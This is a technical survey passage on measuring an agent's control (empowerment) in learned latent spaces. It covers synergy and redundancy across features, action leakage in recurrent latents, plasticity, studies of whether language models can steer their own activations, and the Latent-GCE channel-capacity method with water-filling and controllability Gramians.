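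A two-branch network estimates the effect of an action. One branch predicts as much of the change as it can from the observation alone, and the other also uses the action to predict the rest. In a game where buttons switch on distant lights, simple classifiers used the network's output to identify changes in the lights with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.41 with an attention-based network trained to predict the action. For boxes that the agent can push, the score was 0.78 with the two-branch network, though this varied a lot between runs, and 0.32 with the attention-based one.

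Both branches minimise squared error, so they learn average changes and can miss control over other aspects of a feature's distribution. Suppose one action leaves a feature at 0 and another sends it to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average change is zero for both actions, so the network should find no controlled effect. But the mutual information is 1 bit, since the feature's next value always reveals which action the agent took.

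### Why the scores do not add up

Even exact scores for single features don't determine how much the agent controls in total. In the table below, $a$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are binary choices the agent makes with equal probability, $u$ is a fair coin flipped during the transition, and XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ. The entries give mutual information with the agent's choices, in bits.

| Features | $z_1$ alone | $z_2$ alone | Sum | Both together |
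|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1=a_1$, $z_2=a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $z_1=z_2=a$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $z_1=a$ XOR $u$, $z_2=u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_1=(a_1,\ a_2$ XOR $u)$, $z_2=(a_1,u)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the XOR case, which is the earlier example of the lamp and the coin, neither feature alone is enough to infer the action, but the two together are. Information theorists call this synergy. The baseline comparison also fails to detect it, because the average of $z_1$ is one half for either action.

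If the coin has already landed and its result is part of the present state, causal action influence conditions on that result and assigns 1 bit to $z_1$ alone.

Synergy can easily arise in images. Suppose a camera shakes, and one feature records where an object appears in the image while another records where the background appears. The action shifts the object by $a$, with variance 1, and the shake shifts the whole image by $u$, with variance 10. The object's feature is $a+u$ plus noise of variance 0.1, and the background's feature is $u$. If $a$, $u$ and the noise are independent and Gaussian, the object's feature alone carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/10.1)=0.07$ bits about the action and the background's feature carries none, so both look almost uncontrollable when scored separately. Together they carry $\tfrac12\log_2 11=1.73$ bits, because subtracting the background's feature from the object's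 removes the shake.

The case $z_1=z_2=a$ has the opposite problem, redundancy. Both features correctly score 1 bit, but the second adds no information once we know the first. A common example is a box that moves whenever the agent walks into it. Corcoll and colleagues argue that a network trained to infer the action doesn't need information about the box, because the agent's own movement already reveals the action.

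The chain rule accounts for both kinds of discrepancy:

$$I(A;z_1,z_2)=I(A;z_1)+I(A;z_2\mid z_1)$$

The correct second term is the information $z_2$ adds once $z_1$ is known, which can be less or more than what $z_2$ carries alone. Synergy and redundancy can also cancel, as in the last row of the table, where the sum is correct even though the features duplicate one bit and the other can be read only from both together. A correct sum therefore does not prove that the agent controls the features independently.

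If separate sources of chance affect the features, so that the features are independent given the present state and the action, synergy cannot occur. The total is then at least the highest single score and at most the sum of the single scores. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) assume this kind of independence for their method and also exclude redundant variables, such as a robot's joint angles together with its hand position. They warn that independence need not hold for images.

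Rotating the latent space changes the scores as well. Suppose an agent controls two coordinates independently. An action that moves only the first by one unit gives that coordinate a selectivity of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same action changes each feature by 0.71, so each has a selectivity of 0.5. The joint capacity stays the same because a rotation is invertible.

Mutual information with single features also changes under rotation. If the agent can set each of two coordinates to $+1$ or $-1$ independently, each carries 1 bit and the pair carries 2. The rotated features are proportional to the sum and difference of the coordinates. Each takes three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so each carries 1.5 bits. Their scores add up to 3 bits, although the pair still carries 2.

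For selectivity this dependence is intentional, because the method uses it to choose among encoders that reconstruct equally well. But the choice depends on which actions the agent can take. If the agent can also move diagonally, a diagonal move changes only one of the rotated features, so that feature gets a selectivity of 1. If the agent moves equally well in every direction, selectivity is no higher for one set of axes than for another.

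### Features that matter although no action changes them

A feature can be important for control even if the agent cannot influence it. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts, $s=(y,w,e)$, according to how the next state arises:

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=p(y'\mid y,w,a)\;p(w'\mid w)\;p(e'\mid e)$$

Actions can change $y$, the controllable part, but not $w$, which alters what actions do to $y$. The rest, $e$, is irrelevant to control, and the same researchers prove that an agent can maximise its empowerment without reacting to $e$.

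Wang and colleagues had earlier used a causal graph to make a similar division. In their scheme, $y$ includes everything that actions influence, directly or through other features, and $w$ includes everything else that influences some part of $y$. Their example is a robot in a room with two doors, an obstacle that may block one of them, and a clock. The doors belong to $y$, the obstacle to $w$, and the clock to $e$.

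Causal action influence and the baseline comparison both give $w$ a score of zero, the same as $e$. Keeping only high-scoring features therefore discards $w$. Suppose an agent is beside a door that is unlocked half of the time and that only other people can lock or unlock. The agent either tries to go through or stays. If the agent perceives the lock, it has 1 bit of control over which side it ends up on when the door is unlocked and none when the door is locked, or 0.5 bits on average.

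If the encoder leaves out the lock, an attempt to go through the door fails half of the time for no visible reason. The capacity of that channel is 0.32 bits whether the door is locked or unlocked, so an agent that seeks high empowerment can no longer tell the two states apart.

Finding $w$ requires measuring how each present feature affects the others. Wang and colleagues compute the conditional mutual information between a present feature $S_i$ and a next feature $S'_j$, given the action and all other present features. If the agent tries the door half of the time, the lock carries 0.5 bits of information about the agent's next position, the average of 1 bit when it tries the door and 0 bits when it stays. The clock carries none. The method then keeps every feature that influences something controllable, either directly or through other features. If a guard operates the lock, the method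 keeps the guard as well.

The method trains networks to predict each feature with and without a given input, and counts an influence as real if leaving the input out worsens the prediction by more than a chosen threshold. It was tested on a simulated table where a robot arm could push one of three cubes. Of the other two, one was fixed and one moved at random. Three markers also moved around without touching anything. After 1.8 million transitions, the method classified 90.2% of the 552 possible influences correctly, leaving about 54 errors. One test task was to put the cube the arm could push on top of the fixed one, which requires the fixed cube's position even though the arm cannot move it.

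Even some parts of $y$ can score zero. A box out of the arm's reach has no causal action influence in the present state, and neither does a door that opens one step after the agent presses a button, because the measure covers only one step ahead. A zero score justifies discarding a feature only if it persists across states and over longer horizons, and if the feature does not affect what the agent can control.

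In 2026, Bastankhah and colleagues used a per-feature measure that distinguishes control-relevant features from $e$ without scoring the effect of an action. They added random, uncontrollable dimensions to the observations in three simulated environments and trained encoders by a method that maximises effective empowerment. They then varied one input dimension at a time and measured the variance of the latent features. The variance was roughly a thousand or more times larger for control-relevant dimensions than for the added noise. This measures how sensitive the encoder is to an input, not how much the agent controls it. A lock could score highly because the encoder represents it, even if the agent cannot turn it. In one of the environments, a maze, the only control-relevant dimensions were the agent's own coordinates, so that result gives no evidence about $w$.

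The division into $y$, $w$ and $e$ also assumes that the parts change independently given the present state and the action. The shaking camera violates this, because the same shake moves both the object and the background in the image. As with the coin and the lamp, one needs the background's position to work out the action, even though that position seems to belong in $e$ because no action changes it and it doesn't alter what actions do.

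## Changing the world and changing only the representation

The scores for single features rest on the assumption that a feature changes because something happened outside the network, but features can change in other ways. An agent can turn its camera away from a box instead of moving the box. If the network receives the action as a separate input, the features can differ even when the image doesn't. Some agents can also write to a memory or produce intermediate text, which alters only their later computation.

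### What reaches the sensors

Under the standard definition, any influence an agent has on its sensor readings counts as control, whatever route it takes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that an agent can compute its empowerment from a model of how its actions influence its future sensor readings, without understanding the world's overall dynamics. Suppose a camera faces a screen of random noise that the agent cannot influence, and the agent can open or close a shutter. The camera records a random image when the shutter is open and black when it is closed. The agent's choice can always be identified from the reading, so the agent has 1 bit of control, even though it cannot change anything on the screen.

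Whether to count this depends on the designer's purpose. A robot that can point its camera at eight different pictures has 3 bits of control over what it sees, which is useful if it has to search a room. Looking is also hard to separate from moving, because the camera's direction is part of the state of the world, just like the agent's position on the grid, where walking changed only the position that the sensor reported. A designer who cares only about objects can choose an output that doesn't depend on the viewpoint. This could be the objects' coordinates, or the image from a fixed camera that the agent can't turn or cover, for which the shutter gives 0 bits.

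A written note counts as control if the agent reads it again through its sensors, and so does an internal memory if its contents are part of the output. But an agent can write notes equally well in every state. If it can write a 10-bit note while it acts, every state gains 10 bits and the ranking of states stays the same. If each step allows either a note or a move, the differences between states nearly disappear. A state with two reachable places then has $\log_2(2+1024) = 10.003$ bits and one with eight has $\log_2(8+1024) = 10.011$, compared with 1 bit and 3 bits without the memory.

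Intermediate text has the same effect on a larger scale. One token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 15.6 bits to the next step, whatever the world is like. It therefore makes sense to leave notes and intermediate text out of the output and count them only through what they let the agent do later. A note about which door is locked, for instance, can raise the agent's control over which room it ends up in. (For a language-model agent whose environment consists of text, a message to someone else does act on the world.)

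### Giving the network the action

A recurrent world model summarises the past in a latent state that it updates at every step. Many such models compute the next latent state as $z' = f(z, a, o')$ from the previous latent state $z$, the last action $a$ and the new observation $o'$. The action helps prediction because a single image rarely shows which way a motor is pushing.

Suppose that an agent has four equally likely actions and the world ignores all of them. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can compute it from the uncertainty about the action, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* does:

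$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the outcome is the next observation, the second term is also 2 bits, because the action doesn't change the probability of any observation, and the agent has 0 bits of control. If the outcome is the next latent state, the second term is 0 whenever $f$ gives the four actions different results, and the measured control is 2 bits. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when actions affect the features solely through the world. Information about an action without consequences is of little use to a network, but even a faint trace of it in the latent state gives the full 2 bits unless noise hides it.

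Leakage also removes the differences in empowerment between states. If the latent state copies the action, a walled-in cell on the grid with five actions gets the same 2.32 bits as an open cell. Over several steps, a latent state that keeps every action has the same effect as the sensor described earlier, which recorded the agent's whole action sequence.

The chain rule separates the copied part from the rest:

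$$I(A; O', Z' \mid z) = I(A; O' \mid z) + I(A; Z' \mid O', z)$$

The last term is the information the latent state gives about the action beyond what the new observation gives. It is 2 bits in the world that actions don't affect, and zero on the open grid, where the new position already identifies the action.

### Testing for leakage

The simplest test is to compute the features from the new observation alone and repeat the measurement. The previous latent state can still be used as the context, since it precedes the action. In the example, the value drops from 2 bits to 0.

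A copied action can still be useful when the measurement drops, however. Suppose each of four buttons opens a different door after a one-step delay. The next observation doesn't show which button the agent pressed, but a latent state that stores the press contains correct information about which door is about to open. Measuring control over the observation two steps ahead, again without feeding the actions to the network, gives 2 bits again.

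Another test replays recorded observations under shuffled actions:

1. Record transitions in which the agent chose its actions at random, each with its $z$, $a$ and $o'$.
2. Exchange the actions among the transitions, so that each receives an action $\tilde a$ that has nothing to do with its observation.
3. Compute the latent state again as $\tilde z = f(z, \tilde a, o')$.
4. Measure how much information $\tilde z$ carries about $\tilde a$.

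The observations contain no information about the shuffled actions, so any information about them measured in the last step must have come through the direct input. With a simulator, one can also send one random action to the world and an independent one to the network, then measure how much information the latent state carries about each.

In a world that responds to actions, both versions of this test feed the network combinations that were absent from its training data, such as "go left" with a view from further right. Its output may then be erratic, so the number of bits is only a rough guide. This problem does not arise in a world that ignores actions, because any view can follow any action there.

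The following table gives the results, in bits, for four equally likely actions and a noiseless network.

| Case | Next latent state | Next observation | Observation after that | Shuffled action in replayed latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, lasting effect; latent state ignores the action input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Visible, lasting effect; latent state copies the action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
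| No effect; latent state copies the action | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect one step late; latent state copies the action | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The latent state alone cannot distinguish these cases. Shuffling detects the copy, but only later observations show whether the action changed the world.

Similar swaps exist for latent action models, where information leaks in the opposite direction, from the observations into the action code. These models learn from observations without recorded actions, so they infer a code for each action from the observations before and after it. The code can then store the later observation rather than just the action. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) tests for this by changing the part of the later observation that does not depend on the action and checking whether the code changes too. It also proves, for a linear model under its assumptions,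 that every optimal solution of the training objective makes the code depend on that part.

*CLAW* (2026) takes the code inferred from one transition and applies it in every other context. It calibrates the resulting leakage score against a worst case in which the code is the whole future frame. A low score can also mean that the predictions don't depend on the code, so *CLAW* also measures how strongly they do. The same precaution is useful for recurrent latents, because a latent that no longer responds to anything passes the shuffling test.

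### Plasticity

Observations change an agent as well. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of what an agent observes on what it does. For an agent $\lambda$ and a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, it is

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

where $O_{a:b}$ are the observations from step $a$ to step $b$ and $A_{c:d}$ the actions from step $c$ to step $d$. If the set contains one environment, plasticity measures the influence that occurs there. With a larger set, it measures the most influence that any of the environments would have.

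The arrow stands for generalised directed information, which the paper introduces:

$$I(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(X_a,\dots,X_{\min(b,i)};\; Y_i \mid h_i\big)$$

$h_i$ stands for the $X$ values before the window and the $Y$ values before step $i$. Each term is the information that the $X$ values in the window so far give about $Y_i$ beyond what $h_i$ already gives. If $X_i$ comes after $Y_i$ within a step, the sum uses $X$ only up to step $i-1$. Massey's directed information requires two sequences of equal length that both begin at the first step. The generalised form allows any two windows, so it can measure plasticity during a single phase of learning.

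An agent has positive plasticity in an environment exactly when its observations reduce uncertainty about at least one of its actions. Open-loop agents therefore have none, and neither do agents that always act the same way. Every agent also has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its past actions already determine what it observes.

Plasticity is related to empowerment through a symmetry between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues describe both as rules that map the history so far to a probability distribution over the next signal. If we swap their roles, observations become actions, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity.

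The tension between empowerment and plasticity comes from a conservation law. The information shared by the action and observation sequences, given what came before, is the sum of what flows in each direction, and it cannot exceed what either sequence can carry. For one agent in one environment, over the same pair of windows, empowerment plus plasticity is therefore at most the smaller of two products: the number of action steps times the logarithm of the number of possible actions, and the number of observation steps times the logarithm of the number of possible observations. The bound is tight, and when either quantity reaches it, the other is zero.

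The paper's example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever has no effect in the first room, gains influence from room to room, and fully determines the light in the last. To simplify, suppose the mouse sets the lever to "on" or "off" at each step, and in one of the middle rooms the light follows the lever half of the time and a fair coin otherwise. The light then matches the lever 75% of the time, which gives the mouse 0.19 bits of control per step. The remaining 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the light are the most new information the mouse can react to per step. Control and remaining uncertainty are 0 and 1 bits in the first room, and 1 and 0 bits in the last.

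"Tension" is a strong word for this result, which limits only the sum of empowerment and plasticity. An agent well below the limit can increase both. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent may also alternate between phases of high empowerment and phases of high plasticity. The result concerns effective empowerment, since it holds for one particular agent.

For latent spaces, the most relevant variant replaces the actions with the agent's internal state and measures $I(O_{a:b} \to S_{c:d})$. The paper proposes it without developing it, and leaves the design of estimators to future work. But the chain rule is enough to show that a copied action can crowd out observations. If a latent state can take $M$ values, then

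$$I(A; Z' \mid z) + I(O'; Z' \mid A, z) \le \log_2 M$$

With $M = 4$ and four equally likely actions that don't affect the world, an agent whose latent state copies the action would have maximal latent empowerment. But the copy would use all 2 bits, so the latent state would retain no information about the observation.

### Can language models shift their own activations?

In a language model, each token has a vector of activations, called the residual stream, that successive layers read and add to. Researchers pick a direction in the space of these vectors, treat it as a latent feature, and test whether activations move along it when they prompt the model to move them.

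*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a signal from their own brain and try to change it. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each sentence, projected the average onto a chosen direction and converted the result into a label, 0 or 1. In the prompt, they showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and then asked it to imitate one of the labels. Under "explicit control", the model wrote the next sentence itself. Under "implicit control", the researchers supplied a random sentence, so the model could change only how it processed that sentence.

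The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. One direction was chosen to best separate the moral descriptions from the immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the mean activations for the two labels divided by their pooled standard deviation.

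The moral direction was the easiest to control, and high-variance components were easier to control than low-variance ones. The effect grew with the number of examples, and generally with model size and depth in the network. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control and close to zero in early layers. Ji-An's group also divided the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the principal components they measured. For Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio averaged above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They conclude that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, but they tested only seven components, and the threshold of 1 is a convention.

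Lindsey, at Anthropic, used a simpler task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between their activations and a vector for that word. In all the models, the similarity was higher when they were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, and higher than a baseline of other unrelated words. It usually stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the network, and was often larger in less capable models.

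Some rise would occur without control, because a model's attention carries words from the prompt forward to later tokens. The comparison between "think" and "don't think" accounts for this, since both prompts contain the word. Lindsey also tried pairs of prompts that mention the word positively or negatively without giving an instruction, such as "I often think about" and "I don't often think about". The original version of the paper reports that these pairs produced much smaller gaps or none. It also argues that the shifts Ji-An's group found may be a by-product of the model preparing to write a certain kind of sentence, even when the researchers supplied a different one. It argues that Lindsey's own experiment has a similar weakness.

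In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) extended the copying task to 25 open-weight models. They combined six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control), and the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, above much larger and newer models. Most models could order a concept's strength correctly when asked to think about it at intensities from 1 to 4. They could also place the concept in a particular part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. No model could confine the change to a particular layer. The instruction "do not think about" mostly lowered the concept's strength to its level with no instruction, but not below it.

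The experiment in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) best separates the choice of text from a change in processing. After each sentence, the model received a score computed from its activations, with instructions to raise or lower it. The researchers used 42 such scores, most chosen to have no obvious relation to the text, and scaled each so that its 1st and 99th percentiles on ordinary sentences were 100 points apart. They used control sessions with random scores to remove changes unrelated to the feedback.

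When five models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction after 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models' scores moved by at most one point. But the sentences from the two successful models shifted other models' scores by similar amounts when those models read them. Much of the skill was therefore in learning from the feedback which sentences score well, and a model can do that without access to its own activations.

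The researchers then fixed the sentence and tested ten models for 30 turns. In three of them, the score still differed depending on whether the model was told to raise or lower it. The gap was smallest in Gemma-4-31B, at 0.4 points, while Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.8. In the other seven, it stayed within 0.2 points of zero. These effects are small and rare enough to be compatible with an earlier fixed-sentence study by Aoki and colleagues, which found no reliable control.

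### How these measures differ from a capacity

In these experiments the researchers, not the agent, choose the instruction, which is the channel's input. When the sentence is fixed, the model produces no output that could count as an action. The researchers are measuring something closer to the internal-state form of plasticity, which is the influence of an observation on the agent's state. The model acts only when it writes its own sentence, and that action reaches the activations as text fed back into the input.

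Capacity also counts any distinguishable difference, whereas these studies count only shifts in the requested direction. If a model's activations always moved the opposite way, its score would be negative, but an observer could identify the instruction from them just as well. The network is deterministic, so two prompts that differ in a single word will usually produce slightly different activations on the same sentence. An observer with exact readings could tell the two instructions apart every time. By that standard, the seven models without measurable control would have the same capacity, 1 bit, as the three with some.

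If both instructions are equally frequent and the activations are Gaussian with the same spread under each, a Cohen's $d$ of 1 corresponds to 0.16 bits and a $d$ of 2 to 0.49 bits. With two instructions, the maximum is 1 bit. This conversion counts variation between sentences as noise, although an observer who knows the sentence could allow for it.

The researchers also did not search for the most effective inputs, which calculating a capacity requires. Ji-An and colleagues found that, under explicit control, prompts aimed at a high-variance component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. A capacity calculation could use whichever prompts move the component most, so the effect of the prompt aimed at it understates how far the activations can shift.

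## Treating the latent dynamics as a linear channel with noise

The exact capacity formula for one action and one feature extends to any number of actions and features, as long as the output is a matrix times the input plus Gaussian noise and the input has limited power. Zhao and colleagues built Latent-GCE (latent Gaussian channel empowerment) on this result. They train encoders until the later latent state is approximately a linear function of the encoded actions, then apply the exact formula.

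### Earlier Gaussian methods

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) kept the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm but approximated its sum over outcomes with random samples from a Gaussian for each action sequence. They learned the dynamics with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a mean and an uncertainty. In tasks such as balancing a pole, the states with the highest empowerment were those designers usually choose as goals. But the method still had to list every action sequence.

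Salge and colleagues avoided the list by assuming that, from any state, small actions shift the outcome in proportion to their size. Their quasi-linear approximation takes little more than one matrix decomposition per state but requires known dynamics. *Efficient Empowerment* also used Gaussians, and passed the variance of the actions through a neural network to approximate the overall distribution of outcomes. It proposed encoding states and actions, but its pendulum experiment used known dynamics and no encoders. Latent-GCE learns both the encoders and the matrix from recorded experience.

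### How Latent-GCE works

Let $\phi$ encode observations and $\psi$ encode sequences of $H$ actions, where $H$ is the horizon. With $z_t=\phi(s_t)$ and $b=\psi(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})$, the model is

$$z_{t+H} = G(z_t)\,b + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. A neural network computes the matrix $G(z_t)$ from the starting state. It can depend on that state in any way, so the model can represent a pendulum that responds differently at the top and at the bottom. Only the effect of the encoded actions from a given state has to be linear. In the 2019 version by Zhao and colleagues, $G$ had 1,024 rows and 32 columns, so the network produced 32,768 numbers for each starting state.

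The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat s-s\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat a-a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(z_t)\,b-z_{t+H}\|^2$$

Here $\hat s$ and $\hat a$ are the observation and the action sequence that two decoders reconstruct from their codes. The first two terms discourage the encoders from discarding information. Without them, an encoder could make the last term zero by mapping everything to the same point. The last term pushes both encoders towards codes for which the dynamics are linear.

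Training alternates between estimating empowerment and seeking it:

1. Run the current policy and cut the recorded trajectories into triples: a starting observation, the next $H$ actions and the observation after them.
2. Adjust the encoders, the decoders and the network for $G$ to reduce the loss.
3. For each visited state, compute $G$ and its singular values, and from them the capacity.
4. Use that capacity as the reward for being in the state, improve the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

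The random action sequences that achieve the capacity serve only to compute this reward, and the policy does not carry them out.

### Singular values and water-filling

Any matrix $G$ has a singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of encoded actions, and the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions in latent space. If the agent moves its action code one unit along $v_i$, the latent state moves $\sigma_i$ units along $u_i$ and in no other direction, where $\sigma_i$ is the corresponding singular value in $\Sigma$. The channel therefore separates into independent channels with one input and one output each, like the single-feature example earlier.

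A direction $u_i$ is usually a mixture of features. The gain for feature $j$ alone is the length of the $j$-th row of $G$, so a feature that contributes to several directions can be easy to control even if it is not aligned with any of them.

Suppose the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.1, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. One unit of action along the first direction moves the latent state by three standard deviations of the noise, which is easy to detect. One unit along the second moves it by one standard deviation. Along the third, the agent needs ten units to move it that far.

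If the agent spends power $p_i$ on direction $i$, the capacity is

$$C=\max_{p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i\le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+\sigma_i^2p_i\big)$$

At the best split, a little extra power must bring the same gain in every direction that receives any. The gain from extra power in direction $i$ is proportional to $1/(p_i+1/\sigma_i^2)$, so $p_i+1/\sigma_i^2$ must reach the same level $\mu$ in all of them. Directions where $1/\sigma_i^2$ is already above $\mu$ get nothing:

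$$p_i=\max\!\big(0,\ \mu-1/\sigma_i^2\big)$$

This is the water-filling algorithm, which is like pouring an amount $P$ of water into a vessel whose floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ in section $i$.

In the example, the floors are at 0.11, 1 and 100, and $P=2$. The first 0.89 units of power all go to the first direction, until the water reaches the second floor. The other 1.11 units spread equally over two directions. The result is $p=(1.44,\ 0.56,\ 0)$, with a water level of 1.56, and

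$$C=\tfrac12\log_2(1+9\times1.44)+\tfrac12\log_2(1+1\times0.56)=1.90+0.32=2.22\text{ bits}$$

Splitting the power equally over the three directions would give only 1.78 bits. The third direction would receive power only if the total exceeded 199. Below that, it adds nothing to the capacity, although the agent has some influence along it.

The formula printed in the Latent-GCE papers leaves out the squares on the singular values, which can change the ranking of states as well as the number of bits. Suppose the total power is 1, and one state has a single direction with a singular value of 2 while another has two directions with singular values of 1.5 each. With the squares, the agent has more control in the first state (1.16 bits against 1.09), but omitting them reverses the order (0.79 against 0.81). *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues,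 2026) expresses the capacity using the determinant of the covariance of the outcomes, which includes the squares automatically.

### The link to controllability

Control theory has its own account of what actions can achieve. For linear dynamics $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Ba_t$, repeated substitution gives the state after $H$ steps:

$$x_H=A^Hx_0+\underbrace{\big[A^{H-1}B,\ \dots,\ AB,\ B\big]}_{G}\begin{pmatrix}a_0\\ \vdots\\ a_{H-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

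The first term is where the system drifts without any action, and it has no effect on the capacity. Multiplying $G$ by its transpose gives

$$GG^\top=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}A^kBB^\top(A^\top)^k=W_H$$

which is the finite-horizon controllability Gramian. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$. If $W_H$ has full rank, meaning that none of these is zero, the agent can reach every state in $H$ steps with strong enough actions. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, derived the corresponding result for continuous time, where the capacity comes from water-filling over the Gramian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

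The rank test gives only a yes or no answer, whereas empowerment also depends on how hard each direction is to reach and whether the effect can be distinguished from the noise. The least action energy (sum of squared actions) that moves the state by a displacement $d$ is $d^\top W_H^{-1}d$, which is $1/\sigma_i^2$ for one unit along $u_i$. So when the noise has variance 1, the height of the water-filling floor for $u_i$ is the energy the agent needs to move the state by one standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

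A cart on a frictionless rail shows the difference. At each step, its position changes by its velocity, and its velocity changes by the agent's push. The noise has variance 1, and the total power over all the pushes is 2.

| Horizon | Squared singular values | Full rank? | Power split | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1, 0 | No | 2, 0 | 0.79 bits |
| 2 steps | 2.62, 0.38 | Yes | 2, 0 | 1.32 bits |
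| 3 steps | 7.16, 0.84 | Yes | 1.53, 0.47 | 2.03 bits |

After one step, the agent has changed only the velocity. After two steps, it can reach any combination of position and velocity with some pair of pushes, so the cart passes the rank test. But moving the state in the second direction still takes so much power that the agent does better to put all of its available power into the first. The agent first benefits from controlling both directions at three steps.

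For non-linear systems, the Gramian describes the effect of small actions around one particular path. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) multiply the derivatives of the dynamics along the path the system would follow without any action, to find how much a small action at each moment changes the final state. Over long horizons, the logarithms of these effects, divided by the number of steps, give what they call control Lyapunov exponents. These measure how fast small disturbances grow, as ordinary Lyapunov exponents do, but count only disturbances that the agent can cause.

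Empowerment is high for a pendulum balanced upright because gravity amplifies small pushes near the top, which makes the singular values large. In simulation, a controller with a half-second horizon and too little torque to lift the pendulum directly swung it back and forth until it reached the top after about 13 seconds. The same approach also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

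As with a single feature, however, the result depends on where the noise enters. Suppose deviations grow by half at each step in one state and shrink by half in another, as they might for an upright pole and a heavily damped hanging one. Over three steps, with a total power of 1 and noise of variance 1 added only at the end, empowerment is 1.61 bits in the growing system and 0.60 in the shrinking one. If the noise instead disturbs every action, it is 0.5 bits in both. Tiomkin's group therefore considers noise in the final observation essential for comparing states. Latent-GCE adds its noise at the end, which favours unstable positions.

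In a Latent-GCE model, $GG^\top$ is this local Gramian only if the encoders preserve lengths and angles. Otherwise, it measures distance in latent units and energy in units of the action code, which need not correspond to physical effort.

### What Latent-GCE achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with two methods that infer actions from their results. All three learned to keep a ball near the centre of a box, where it can move in every direction. Only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. Its map of the pendulum's empowerment settled within about 200,000 steps of experience, and its policy settled within about a million. When balancing a pole on a cart, Latent-GCE performed about as well by the end of training as agents rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright.

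These tests provide little evidence about latent spaces. In the classic control tasks where the agent received the state directly, both encoders were the identity function, so $G$ related the real actions to the real state. The tests do show that a network can learn a useful matrix $G$ from experience, without known dynamics.

The image-based pendulum tests the encoders. The agent received two consecutive 64 by 64 pixel images, since a single image doesn't show the speed. With the pendulum starting upright, the researchers applied clockwise torque, no torque or anticlockwise torque, predicted the later latent state, and decoded it into an image. The decoded images matched the real ones in all three cases. Estimated empowerment was highest around the upright position, and the policy swung the pendulum up and balanced it there. The baseline, a variational method from 2015, didn't assign a high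 value to the upright position.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with learned encoders and a horizon of 64 steps. Over episodes of 200 steps, the trained policy kept the robot's torso at its standing height of about 1, whereas a random policy let it fall. This shows the reward was useful for standing, but there was no independent value of Hopper's empowerment to compare the reward with.

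For the pendulum, Latent-GCE's estimates agree with an analytical solution that the researchers call the ground truth. But this solution also assumes Gaussian noise and treats the effect of three successive actions as linear. The agreement therefore shows that Latent-GCE can recover the linear approximation from images, not that the approximation is close to the true capacity. Because the maps were normalised, the agreement is also only about the ranking of states.

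Latent-GCE's estimates also varied less across ten training runs, relative to their average, than those of the other sample-based methods. This makes it a steadier reward, although its estimates could still be wrong.

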